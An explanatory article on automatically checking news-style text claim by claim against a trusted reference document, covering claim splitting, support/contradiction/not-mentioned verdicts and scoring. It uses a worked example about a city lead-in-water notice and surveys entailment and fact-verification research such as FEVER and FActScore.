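# Checking news-style text claim by claim against a reference document

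## The task and where it came from

Claim-by-claim checking tests whether a news-style text agrees with a document that someone has chosen to trust. A program splits the text into single statements and checks whether the document supports each one, contradicts it or does neither. The method grew out of research in the 2000s on whether computers could draw simple inferences from text. Researchers later applied it to the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write fluent prose that can contain errors.

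### What goes in and what comes out

The program needs two texts: an article and a reference document to check it against, such as a report, an official notice or an original news story. The article is often a reconstructed article, meaning one written or rewritten, usually by a language model, from a source or from facts in that source. A newsroom that has a model turn press releases into short stories produces reconstructed articles. So does a propagandist who has a model rewrite a genuine report with a few details changed.

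Between the two texts and the result lie three steps.

1. Split. The program breaks the article into atomic claims, single statements that a reader can judge one at a time and cannot usefully split further. Researchers call this step decomposition. A claim such as "she denied it" means little outside its paragraph, so the program may also have to put names in place of pronouns.
2. Judge. A verifier, usually a language model, compares each claim with the reference document and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
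3. Combine. A rule turns the verdicts on single claims into one result for the whole article, for example the share of supported claims, or an alarm if any claim fails. This is aggregation.

The output is a list of claims with a verdict for each, and usually an overall score. An editor may care more about the list because it shows which sentences need fixing. Both the list and the score measure faithfulness, the agreement between an article and its reference document. Faithfulness differs from truth because the document can be wrong, incomplete or out of date.

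### A city water notice

Suppose that a city publishes a notice on 3 March with this content:

- Residents complained about their water in January.
- In February the city sampled 240 homes and found lead above the legal limit in 12, all east of the river.
- The city has asked those 12 households to drink bottled water.
- The mayor said that pipe replacement could begin in May.
- Nobody has reported an illness.

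On 10 March a news site runs a reconstructed article about the lead. Decomposition yields five atomic claims:

- (A) Tests found too much lead in 12 of 240 homes.
- (B) The city asked households east of the river to drink bottled water.
- (C) Pipe replacement will begin in May.
- (D) Two children have fallen ill.
- (E) The water department received a fine last year.

Claim A is faithful to the notice, while the other four each raise a different problem. A reader with only the article cannot tell this, because all five claims are equally plausible and plainly worded.

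### Textual entailment

Judging is the oldest of the three steps. It relies on a relation that computational linguists call textual entailment. One text entails another if people who read the first would normally infer the second. For instance, a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot makes cars.

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first public contest in recognising this relation, with support from PASCAL, a European research network. The results appear in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). The organisers collected pairs of short texts, mostly from news, and had two people label each pair. They kept the roughly 80% of pairs on which the two agreed, then discarded a further 13% that looked controversial. Half of the remaining pairs were true entailments, so a program that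 always gave the same answer would score 50%. The competing programs scored between 50 and 60%, and some of the best did little more than compare words.

One entry already resembled the modern method. A system by Elena Akhmatova of Macquarie University, described in the same PASCAL volume, broke each sentence into "atomic propositions", minimal statements whose truth does not depend on that of any other. "Coffee boosts energy and provides health benefits" became two propositions. The system reported an entailment only if a theorem prover, a program that carries out formal deductions, could derive every proposition in the second text from some proposition in the first. It scored 52%, hardly better than guessing. One of its mistakes was to infer that Lyon is the capital of France from a sentence calling Lyon the country's gastronomic capital.

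Later contests moved closer to news checking. In 2009 NIST, the US standards agency, set out a pilot task in its *RTE5 Pilot Guidelines*. Given a statement no longer than a clause, systems had to find every sentence that entailed it in ten newswire documents on one topic. Two years later, in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues described dividing sentences from machine-made news summaries into simpler statements. One sentence about Martha Stewart's coming release from prison and her new look on a Newsweek cover became four statements. They also changed "prison" to "Alderson Federal Prison Camp" so that the statement made sense alone.

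The programs still performed poorly. The best of the 13 teams scored 48 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrongly chosen and missed sentences, while taking the top five hits from a search engine scored 37.

### FEVER

Entailment contests gave programs the text to reason from, or at least a short list of candidate sentences. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) required programs to find the evidence as well. The dataset, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, holds 185,445 claims about the contents of Wikipedia. Annotators wrote short claims, each about a single fact, based on sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping in a similar or dissimilar person or thing, or making them more general or more specific.

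In a separate round, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. Some claims required combining several sentences. For example, confirming that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States requires one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank.

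Thorne and colleagues' first program for the task searched for relevant pages, picked sentences from them and then ran an entailment model. Picking the right sentences was the hardest part. The program chose the right label for 51% of claims, where guessing would get a third. Its score fell to 32% when it also had to produce the correct evidence for supported or refuted claims.

A reference document removes much of the difficulty of finding evidence, because the program no longer has to search an encyclopedia, though it still has to find the relevant passage in the document. FEVER supplied its claims ready-made, one at a time, whereas a program checking a news article must first split it into claims.

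### Consistency checks for machine summaries

Research on automatic summaries dealt with whole passages, and the reference document was the article being summarised. Summarisers that write new sentences, rather than only copying existing ones, turned out to invent things. In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) found fake facts in nearly 30% of the outputs of a leading system of the time. The errors could be small, as when one summary dated the development of the video game Space Invaders to 1970 instead of the late 1970s, the date given in the article.

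That example comes from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), in which Kryściński, McCann and colleagues built an automatic checker called FactCC. It compares each sentence of a summary with the entire source article, since one summary sentence may condense several passages. To train it, they took sentences from news articles and altered some of them by swapping names, numbers or pronouns or inserting a "not". On 503 sentences from real summaries, which they labelled themselves, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with consistent and inconsistent sentences weighted equally. The same kind of model scored about 52% after training on ordinary entailment data or on FEVER. So the skill measured in the earlier contests did not carry over by itself to summaries of full news articles.

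Kryściński and colleagues also distinguished consistency checking from fact-checking, which tests a statement against all available knowledge. Consistency checking tests it against one document "without guarantee that the information is true".

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave annotators 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries of each, four written by machines and one by the journalist. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. Some of these errors distorted the article's own content, but more often the summaries added outside material, and over 90% of those additions were wrong.

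Some of the other additions were correct. An article about the race for London mayor didn't give the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and a language model's summary both included "2016". The year is right, but a strict check against the article would still flag it. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they were factual and improved the summary, though they noted that researchers disagreed about this.

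They also found that automatic measures built on entailment tracked the annotators' judgments of faithfulness more closely than the standard measures, which reward a summary for resembling a human-written one. This gave later researchers a reason to base their checking methods on entailment-style judgments.

### FActScore

The sentence remained an awkward unit, because one sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, counted 4.4 pieces of information in an average sentence by ChatGPT, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A checker that demands full support fails the whole sentence for one slip, and a "partly supported" label leaves annotators to argue about how much is enough. Min and colleagues therefore split the text into what they called atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each. The score of a text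 is then a simple fraction:

score = (atomic facts that the knowledge source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the text)

A biography with 30 atomic facts, 21 of them supported, scores 70%. A model's score is the average over the texts it writes, excluding prompts it declines to answer.

In the test, three commercial systems wrote biographies of 183 people from the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. A language model split each biography into atomic facts, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71%. All three scored worse on obscure people than on famous ones.

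This labour cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also automated it. One language model split the text into facts, a search program fetched relevant Wikipedia passages, and a second model judged each fact. The best automatic version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. The scores are averages, so wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out, and Min and colleagues state that their program is less reliable on individual facts.

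The method treats support as relative. Min and colleagues do not ask whether a fact is true everywhere and for everyone, only whether a source that the user trusts supports it. Their formula rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
- Every fact counts the same.
- The source does not contradict itself.

Biographies and Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting all three conditions, but news fits them less well. Under equal weights, a misspelt street name lowers an article's score as much as a false report of a death. The score also ignores omissions, so a text can score well even if it leaves out something its readers needed. Min and colleagues warn that the method may not suit nuanced human writing with intentional or implicit deception, and much misinformation is of that kind.

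The design has lasted all the same. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps both the division into splitting and judging and the three assumptions.

### How a journalist's fact-check differs

The survey *Automated Fact Checking* (2018) describes fact-checking in journalism as assessing whether a spoken or written claim is true, which includes finding evidence, understanding the context and reasoning about what can be inferred. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides the automated version into claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. In a check against a reference document, someone has already chosen the article and the evidence, so the program covers the verdict and perhaps some of the justification, if it also shows the passage it relied on.

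Choosing which claims to check takes up much of a fact-checker's working life. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents for *Show Me the Work*. The sample is small, though no new themes came up in the last two interviews. The fact-checkers pick claims from trending social media posts and tips from the public. An editor in Nigeria described a weekly meeting where staff discuss which trending claims can be checked. Adair (2013) writes in *Principles of PolitiFact* that readers of the American fact-checking site often ask how it chooses claims, so it republishes its procedures a couple of times a year.

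For the people Warren and colleagues interviewed, finding evidence was the core of the job. They want primary sources, such as court documents, official statements or raw data, and some avoid citing news reports because these already contain an interpretation. They check a dataset's methods and dates, and they compare sources with one another. When no document settles the question, they call an expert, as a Ukrainian journalist did to find out whether an environmental figure was realistic. The team often decides the verdict together, and at one Polish organisation everyone on the team has to agree before an article goes out.

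Programs that attempt the whole job of fact-checking have had a mixed reception. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which journalists judged that one tool had classified only 59% of claims accurately and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. Checking against a supplied document is narrower and much cheaper, and a program can repeat it for every claim in thousands of articles. Min and colleagues automatically scored 6,500 biographies, which they estimated would have cost $26,000 with human annotators.

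A reporter who doubted the water story could ask the laboratory for its results, call local doctors about the two children, and check whether the city's notice was accurate. The program compares five claims with the notice of 3 March, which it treats as accurate.

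## Supported, contradicted or not mentioned

Whoever builds a checker must first decide how firmly a document has to settle a claim. Logical proof is too strict a test for news, because little in ordinary prose follows from anything else with certainty. The usual test is the looser one from the entailment contests: in the wording of NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a reader of the text would typically infer that the statement is "most likely true". Lecture slides from the University of Washington define contradiction to match: given the events in the text, those in the statement are highly unlikely. For an article and its reference document, this yields three verdicts:

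- Supported: a careful reader of the document would conclude that the claim is most likely true.
- Contradicted: a careful reader would conclude that the claim is very unlikely to be true.
- Not mentioned: a careful reader could draw neither conclusion.

The reader may use ordinary knowledge to understand the document, such as that H2O is water, but may not add outside facts about the events.

A verdict describes how a claim relates to a document. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that a claim can be true or false in the world even when the evidence at hand doesn't settle which. "Not mentioned" is a slightly misleading name because it covers both documents that never touch the subject and documents that discuss it at length without settling the claim.

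"Not mentioned" is harder to judge when the reference contains related text that doesn't settle the claim. Qiu and colleagues collected 250 examples in which an automatic rule had paired a scientific claim with related text and assumed that the text left the claim open. Two annotators found that in almost 11% of them the text did settle the claim, or the example was ambiguous or invalid. Programs do worse if they learn from easy cases, and one model that had learned the label from examples with blank evidence fields recognised none of 54 confirmed examples with related text.

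*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a checker for long answers by language models, counts a claim with several parts as supported only if the evidence supports every part, and as contradicted if the evidence contradicts any part. For example, a source that gave the year as 1995 would contradict the whole claim "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California".

### The five claims about the water notice

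Claim A, that tests found too much lead in 12 of 240 homes, gets "supported". The city wrote "above the legal limit" where the article has "too much", but any reader would infer the second from the first. Claim E, about last year's fine, gets "not mentioned".

Claim D, that two children have fallen ill, is labelled "contradicted", but only on the loose standard. The city wrote that nobody had reported an illness, which could be true even if two children were sick and their parents had told no one. Most readers would still take the notice to mean that there were no known cases, which conflicts with the two cases in the article.

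Claim B is that the city asked households east of the river to drink bottled water. The notice concerns 12 households, all east of the river. A checker who takes B to mean some households there will call it supported, but one who takes it to mean the whole district will probably call it contradicted, since the city would have put a district-wide request in the notice.

A stricter reader who takes the claim in the same broad sense will choose "not mentioned", because nothing in the notice rules out requests to other households. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, likewise allows "refuted" only if the evidence contains a positive statement that is logically incompatible with the claim. So three competent readers can reach three different verdicts on the same sentence.

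According to claim C, pipe replacement will begin in May. The mayor said that it could begin then, which doesn't rule out the claim, so "contradicted" is hard to defend. A lenient reader will choose "supported" because the difference seems too small to matter, while a strict one will choose "not mentioned" because the article presents a possibility as a certainty. The strict reading is better for news because residents may plan around the date.

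### Why many checkers use two labels

Many checkers avoid some of these choices by merging "contradicted" and "not mentioned" into one label, "unsupported", partly because annotators often can't agree on which of the two applies. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 26,000 claims that may each depend on up to four Wikipedia articles, gives the example of a claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence is a sentence in which the English director Christopher Nolan makes *The Dark Knight* in 2010. "English" seems to contradict "American", but Bale could have made another film that year. When another annotator relabelled 100 of the *HoVer* claims, 63% of the labels matched the originals under the three-way scheme and 90% under the two-way scheme.

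Contradictions can also be too rare to justify a label of their own. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model-written text with web search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and did not settle 135, and the team then merged the contradicted and unsettled claims. How rare contradictions are depends on who wrote the text. A model that strays from its source mostly adds information, whereas a propagandist who changes the details of a genuine report deliberately contradicts it.

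The merged label can cover many kinds of problem. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) instructs OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to assign NOT_SUPPORTED to a claim if any important part is missing from the evidence, contradicts it, has the wrong number, date or name, or is too broad. Under such a scheme, claims D and E get the same flag. If the fine is on the public record, the reporter has added correct background, but the editor sees the same flag on it as on the claim about two sick children, who may not exist.

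An experiment suggests that people catch more contradictions when these are marked separately from supporting evidence. In *eTracer*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people answers alongside their source texts and asked whether each sentence was fit to cite as it stood. Some sentences had both supporting and contradicting passages in the sources, so they should have been rejected. Participants rejected 28% of these with the plain sources and 23% when the screen highlighted only supporting passages, a difference that could be chance. When the screen also showed contradicting passages in red, they rejected more, but still only 52%. Human annotators had chosen the highlights, so model errors did not affect the results.

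Some recent systems keep three labels. *DeepFact* (2026), which checks long research reports, uses "supported", "inconclusive" and "contradictory". This gives news editors only part of what they need, because an invented event gets the same label as a true background fact if the document mentions neither. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates the problem with an article about the 2019 approval of an Ebola vaccine. A summary that says regulators rejected the vaccine contradicts the article, while one that says China started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it.

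The survey's terms for these errors are intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which correspond roughly to the distortions and additions that Maynez and colleagues found in summaries of BBC articles.

When the reference document doesn't mention a claim, checking whether the claim is true or invented requires another source. *MiRANews* (2021) introduced a dataset that pairs each news article with related documents. Its manual analysis of 30 summaries separated wrong additions from correct background knowledge and from facts that appeared only in the related documents.

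### From "contradicted" to "false"

All of these labels describe faithfulness. Someone who sees "contradicted" beside a sentence usually wants to go further and conclude that the sentence is false. That inference needs four premises:

1. The document is accurate.
2. The document was still current at the time of the article.
3. The article and the document concern the same people, place and period.
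4. The checker read the claim correctly.

A claim that the document contradicts is very probably false if all four hold, but it may be true if any of them fails.

The notice, dated 3 March, is too old to settle claim D. Two children could have fallen ill on 6 March, after the notice and before the article, in which case both were right when published. News is especially prone to this, since reporters often write because something has changed since the last official statement. Claims about a current state, such as whether anyone is ill, go out of date quickly, while the results of February's tests stay the same unless someone corrects the record. A verifier that has both dates could therefore reasonably return "not mentioned" for D.

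The news text is inaccurate if the laboratory mixed up its samples or if officials played down reports of illness. Comparing it with the reference document would not reveal either problem.

The premise about people, place and period is a long-standing problem in entailment research. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) gives the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific Ocean and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that such pairs caused little disagreement among annotators, although more was expected, particularly in abstract writing such as government documents. Annotators seem to assume that two sentences shown together describe the same event. This makes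 their labels consistent, but it can mislead a news checker. If an accurate article about lead in a neighbouring town were checked against this city's notice, several of its claims would be marked as contradicted.

Claim B shows how the last premise can fail. If the reporter meant only the 12 households but the checker took the sentence to cover the whole district, the contradiction comes from the checker's reading.

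### From "supported" to "true"

Inferring that a supported claim is true depends on the same premises. If the city miscounted, claim A is supported but false. If the 10 March article had repeated that nobody had reported an illness, that claim would be supported even if two families had called the health department on 8 March. If a site copied the notice under another city's name and the atomic claims left out the city, every claim would match the notice, but readers would be told of a lead problem in the wrong place. A checker that reads B loosely accepts a sentence that could lead a whole district to buy bottled water.

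A failed premise is more likely to go unnoticed in a sentence that has passed the check, because few people investigate it further, while an editor who sees "contradicted" has a reason to look again.

"Not mentioned" doesn't justify concluding that a claim is true or that it is false. Calling it false requires the further assumption that the document would have included the fact if it were true. That is reasonable for an order to evacuate the district but not for last year's fine, which a city has little reason to bring up in a notice about lead. *LLMpedia* warns that a model without an explicit rule treats silence as refutation and so labels too many claims false. Many fact-checking organisations also mark a claim as refuted merely because they found no evidence for it, according to the annotation instructions of *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims from such organisations.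 Its annotators had to relabel those cases as "not enough evidence", though they could keep "refuted" where evidence made the claim unlikely.

### When readers split over the verdict

Disputes like those over B and C also occur in real data. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) starts from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Crowd workers turned each question into a statement, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Other workers read a relevant Wikipedia article section by section and marked whether each section supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. Two people judged every section, and three more judged it if either of the first two had found evidence. The dataset, later known as AmbiFC, has about 11,000 claims.

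The workers agreed completely on 63,201 sections. They split between supported and neutral on 20,366, between refuted and neutral on 10,778, and between supported and refuted on 6,248. Most disputes, like the one over claim C, were therefore about whether the claim could be judged from the text at all. Overall, Fleiss' kappa was 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In 15% of cases, some sections supported a claim and others refuted it, often because the answer depended on place or time. For example, a legal drinking age of 18 is right for the United Kingdom but wrong for the United States. Search queries tend to leave out such details, so these figures probably overstate how hard it is to check claims from a full news article. When three annotators judged 50 of Song and colleagues' claims, all three agreed on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.73.

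Researchers disagree about what to do with the contested cases. The 2021 team forced a single label, using a program called MACE to resolve disagreements and discarding the most uncertain 5% of annotations. A single label makes it possible to score and compare verifiers, but the scores are less reliable if the labels are arbitrary.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, drew 1,749 examples from 14 datasets after removing statements too vague to check. They still judged 6.7% mislabelled and at least 9.1% ambiguous. Of the ambiguous examples, 38% were ambiguous because of incomplete or indirect information in the document, 30% because of vague wording, 20% because of knowledge a reader might lack, and 10% because of rounding or numerical precision. Correcting the errors and removing the ambiguous examples dropped MiniCheck, a specialised verifier, from second to fifth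 among nine models. Seo and colleagues suspect that each dataset had its own conventions for doubtful cases. They keep single labels for clear cases and set the rest aside, which suits a benchmark, but a newsroom has to decide about the unclear cases too.

The opposing view is that a forced label hides what an editor needs to know. One alternative is to predict how annotators would divide, for example 60% supported and 40% neutral, as Max Glockner and colleagues did with AmbiFC in 2024. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, object that such figures are hard to interpret. Sun, Warren and colleagues similarly argue, in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, that a number or a hedge doesn't show users which pieces of evidence conflict.

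Staliūnaitė and Vlachos propose rewriting the claim until the evidence clearly supports it. For example, they check "The king of Cambodia does have power" against a passage about a king who had no political power but whose word carried influence. The rewritten claim is that the king has no political power but has had influence. Annotators produced 1,501 such revisions, passing each claim to another person until someone judged it supported or three revisions had failed. About half needed only one edit. Human evaluators judged that a model trained on the results rewrote claims successfully 72% of the time.

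Asking annotators to record their doubts takes less work. For *VeriTrail* (2025), a system that checks model output against its sources, annotators labelled 560 claims and could report uncertainty. They agreed less on claims that at least one of them had marked as uncertain. A review of the disagreements found some plain mistakes and some reasonable differences in interpretation.

More evidence does not reliably make people agree. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the same annotators judged statements against text and against visual evidence. Disagreement fell for some statements and rose for others, with no clear overall decrease.

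Rewriting works well for the water story. Claim C becomes "The mayor said that pipe replacement could begin in May," and claim B becomes "The city asked 12 households east of the river to drink bottled water." A revision gives one reading that the evidence supports, but Staliūnaitė and Vlachos acknowledge that it may not be what the writer meant. So an editor who accepts the new version of B has to print it, because readers of the old sentence may still think the whole district is affected.

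## Splitting an article into claims

A verifier checks only the claims it receives. If the splitting step drops a detail or changes a word, the verdict applies to a statement that isn't in the article. Most recent checkers use a language model for this step and control it with written instructions, called a prompt.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, published their prompt in full. Their program handles one sentence at a time and also gives the model the two sentences before it and the two after it. The model works in four steps:

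1. Select. The model decides whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute, and keeps only that part.
2. Rewrite. It replaces pronouns, partial names and abbreviations so that the sentence makes sense alone. It may use only the surrounding text for this, not its own knowledge.
3. Relate. It lists the links between parts of the sentence, such as cause, time order, comparison, negation or who said what.
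4. Split. It divides the sentence into the smallest factual statements that still keep those links.

### One sentence, three splits

Claims B and C from the water story could have come from a single sentence. Call the city Harwick, and suppose that the article contained this passage:

> Harwick found too much lead in 12 of the 240 homes it tested. In a belated but welcome move, it has asked households east of the river to drink bottled water, and pipe replacement will begin in May.

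The model drops "belated but welcome" because it is opinion. It replaces "it" with "Harwick" and adds the city's name to "pipe replacement". The model can split the sentence at "and" because the two facts it joins are independent. The table compares this split with two worse ones. The city's notice covers only 12 households and gives May as a possibility.

| Split | Claims | Supported by the notice, read strictly |
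|---|---|---|
| Good | (1) Harwick has asked households east of the river to drink bottled water. (2) Harwick's pipe replacement will begin in May. | 0 of 2 |
| Too fine | (1) Harwick has households. (2) Harwick has a river. (3) Harwick has asked some households to drink bottled water. (4) The households that Harwick asked are east of the river. (5) Harwick's pipe replacement will begin. (6) Harwick's pipe replacement will begin in May. | 4 of 6 |
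| Meaning lost | (1) Harwick has asked households to drink bottled water. (2) Harwick's pipe replacement could begin in May. | 2 of 2 |

The split that is too fine loses the error about bottled water, because each piece is correct and none suggests that the request went to the whole district. Undisputed facts, such as the existence of the river, also raise the score. The split that loses meaning drops "east of the river" and softens "will" to "could", which removes both of the article's errors. Huang (2025) similarly warns in *DecMetrics* that if a model corrects a false statement about someone's birth while splitting a biography, the biography gets a high score that it doesn't deserve.

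Researchers use different names for the qualities of a good split, but they mostly ask for these:

- Atomicity: each claim makes a single statement.
- Coverage: the claims together contain everything checkable in the original.
- Self-containedness: a reader can understand each claim without the surrounding text.
- No duplicates: no claim repeats another in different words.
- Fidelity to the article: each claim follows from the original sentence, mistakes included.

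### Sentences worth checking

Not every sentence makes a factual claim. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, had annotators sort the sentences in 500 Chinese answers written by a language model. Of 2,907 sentences, 2,484 stated facts, 258 gave opinions, such as "Stephen Hawking is the greatest scientist in history", and 64 gave instructions. The rest included rhetorical questions and sentences that only connected others. The annotators split only the factual sentences, which produced 4,956 atomic claims, about two per sentence.

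Many news sentences mix fact with opinion. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) instructs the model to extract only the factual part, so "The innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y". The verifier then doesn't have to judge praise, but this also removes loaded words before anyone examines them. For example, "belated" in the Harwick article implies that the city was slow. The notice has dates relevant to that claim, since residents complained in January and the city took its samples in February. An editor may want a list of the words the model dropped.

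Statements about the future cause a worse problem. Liu and colleagues exclude predictions, and Magomere and colleagues exclude speculation that the text doesn't attribute to anyone. A model that applied either rule strictly might discard "pipe replacement will begin in May", the sentence residents are most likely to plan around. A prompt for news should therefore specify that announced plans and dates are checkable claims.

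Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who asks a language model a question cares about every fact in the answer, though they concede that others may disagree. The assumption suits a check against a reference document because checking one more claim takes little extra work. An editor can ignore a verdict on a trivial claim but won't see a claim that the selection step removed.

### Claims that stand alone

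Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, illustrate decontextualization with a sentence about Albert Einstein publishing special relativity in 1905 and receiving the Nobel Prize in 1921. Splitting it at "and" gives a second claim that begins with "He". Their program detects the missing name and restores it.

Pronouns are easier to resolve than other ambiguities in a claim. A surname may fit several people, "the plant" may fit several factories, and "higher" needs something to compare with. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue that a claim should contain enough context to stand alone (decontextuality) but as little added context as possible (minimality). They call claims that meet both conditions molecular facts because they are somewhat larger than atomic ones. Their method prompts a model twice, first to list what is ambiguous in a sentence and then to rewrite the sentence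 to resolve only those ambiguities.

Minimality matters because any added detail could also be wrong. Suppose a model expands claim C to "Harwick, which found too much lead in 12 of 240 homes, will begin replacing pipes in May." This sentence includes claim A, so if the article had given the wrong number of homes, the verifier could reject the claim about the pipes because of an unrelated error.

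In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) treat this as a conflict between two steps, since decomposition removes information from a claim and decontextualization adds it. They tested a single prompt that does both. They also gave the verifier both versions of the claim, so that it judges the small one and uses the longer one only as context. In the Harwick example, the longer sentence would show which city's pipes the claim concerns, but the verifier would judge only the start date.

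Splitters often add too much context to claims. Liu and colleagues compared three splitters on 200 long answers by GPT-4, with a language model as judge. VeriScore, the checker by Song and colleagues, had the highest share of self-contained claims, at 98% against 95% for the TriQua splitter. The TriQua claims followed from the source text slightly more often, at 98.5% against 97%. Liu and colleagues also read through the results and found that VeriScore sometimes added details that weren't in the source. The gaps are small and automatic judges are noisy, but an invented detail would make a verifier flag an accurate article.

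Sometimes the surrounding text doesn't settle what a sentence means. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, a splitter that labels such sentences "Cannot be disambiguated". The prompt by Magomere and colleagues has a similar option. Refusing to guess is sensible, but it leaves the sentence unchecked. A newsroom should show the sentence to an editor, since it may confuse readers too.

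### How fine to split

Researchers disagree about how large a claim should be. The FActScore prompt by Min and colleagues is meant to produce claims that each contain one piece of information. Magomere and colleagues ran that prompt on a small Llama model and got an average of 23 claims per text. Their own splitter averaged 8, and an earlier system, which learns when to leave text whole, averaged 1.7. From one sentence about Harrison Ford's birth and parents, the FActScore prompt produced "1942 is a year", "July is a month" and several versions of the statement that he was born in 1942.

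Three annotators also rated the splits without knowing which method had produced them. The FActScore claims and those from the best rival methods covered the original sentences equally well, but almost every FActScore set contained duplicates.

Smaller claims make errors easier to locate. Magomere and colleagues describe a sentence stating that Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honours there. Their splitter left the sentence whole, and the verifier accepted all of it, although the evidence mentioned the honours and a fellowship but not attendance.

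The system that averaged 1.7 claims had the same weakness on a larger scale. It recognised 94% of the supported answers in a set by Microsoft's Copilot, but only 8% of the unsupported ones. An unsupported answer usually mixes right and wrong statements, so the wrong ones can be missed among the right ones. The system also did poorly in that test partly because long claims make poor search queries, which matters less when the reference document is supplied.

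Coarser claims are better at keeping conditions and dates. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." RefChecker, a program that writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, turns part of this sentence into "France has population of 64.5 million". This drops the date and the exclusion, so a verifier could reject the claim by comparing it with a figure for another year. VeriScore keeps the whole sentence as one claim, but then one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail, even if the population figure is correct.

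TriQua is a compromise that represents a complicated claim as a core statement with separate qualifiers attached. In the France claim, the core is the population figure, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion. The verifier reads all the parts together but marks which ones are wrong. As in FActScore, the score is the share of units that are supported, but each distinct core statement or qualifier counts as one unit. If only the year is wrong, the France claim scores two out of three.

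Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies that people had already scored. Across five models, the TriQua score differed from the human score by about 8 percentage points on average, and with every model it was closer than RefChecker or VeriScore. The gap grew to between 9 and 10 points when they counted each claim as a single unit, which suggests that the partial credit helped. Biographies suit the format because they consist largely of names, dates and posts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that checking every qualifier can make the method too strict, and strong models judged short claims better without splitting them.

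Partial credit keeps FActScore's equal weights, so an evacuation order with the wrong street could still score two out of three. An editor would learn more from seeing which qualifier was marked wrong than from the score.

Magomere and colleagues argue that no single claim size is correct. A verifier works best on claims like those it was trained on, so they trained their splitter with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. The reward combined scores for correct formatting, the accuracy of the verifier's verdict on the resulting claims, and a checklist of qualities such as explicit names and any necessary dates.

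A splitter rewarded only for formatting and the verifier's accuracy learned to produce fewer, larger claims. It did better than the untrained model on the kind of biography it had trained on, but worse on a set of answers from other fields. The right claim size depends partly on the verifier, but a splitter tuned only to one verifier also learns that verifier's peculiarities.

For news, the safest rule is to separate facts joined only by "and", and to keep each fact's time, place, condition and source attached to it. A rewrite can easily change those details. The claim "the city asked households" also leaves out which households, which any reader of the Harwick story would know.

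### Measuring the quality of a split

Huang scores a split with three numbers, each of which relies on a model trained to recognise entailment:

- Completeness is the probability that all the claims put together entail the original text.
- Correctness is the share of claims that the original text entails. Despite the name, it measures agreement with the article and not truth.
- Semantic entropy measures variety. The program puts two claims in the same group if either entails the other, then calculates −Σ P ln P, where P is each group's share of the claims.

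The three Harwick splits show why one number is not enough. The good split has two unrelated claims, so its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. The overly fine split has six claims but only two groups, one about the households and one about the pipes, because small claims such as "Harwick has a river" follow from larger ones. Its entropy is slightly lower, about 0.64, despite the extra claims.

The split that loses meaning matches the good split on correctness, because both its claims follow from the article on a loose reading, and on entropy, because the claims are unrelated to each other. Only its completeness score should be lower, since "could begin" doesn't entail "will begin". An unsplit sentence would have perfect completeness and correctness but zero entropy.

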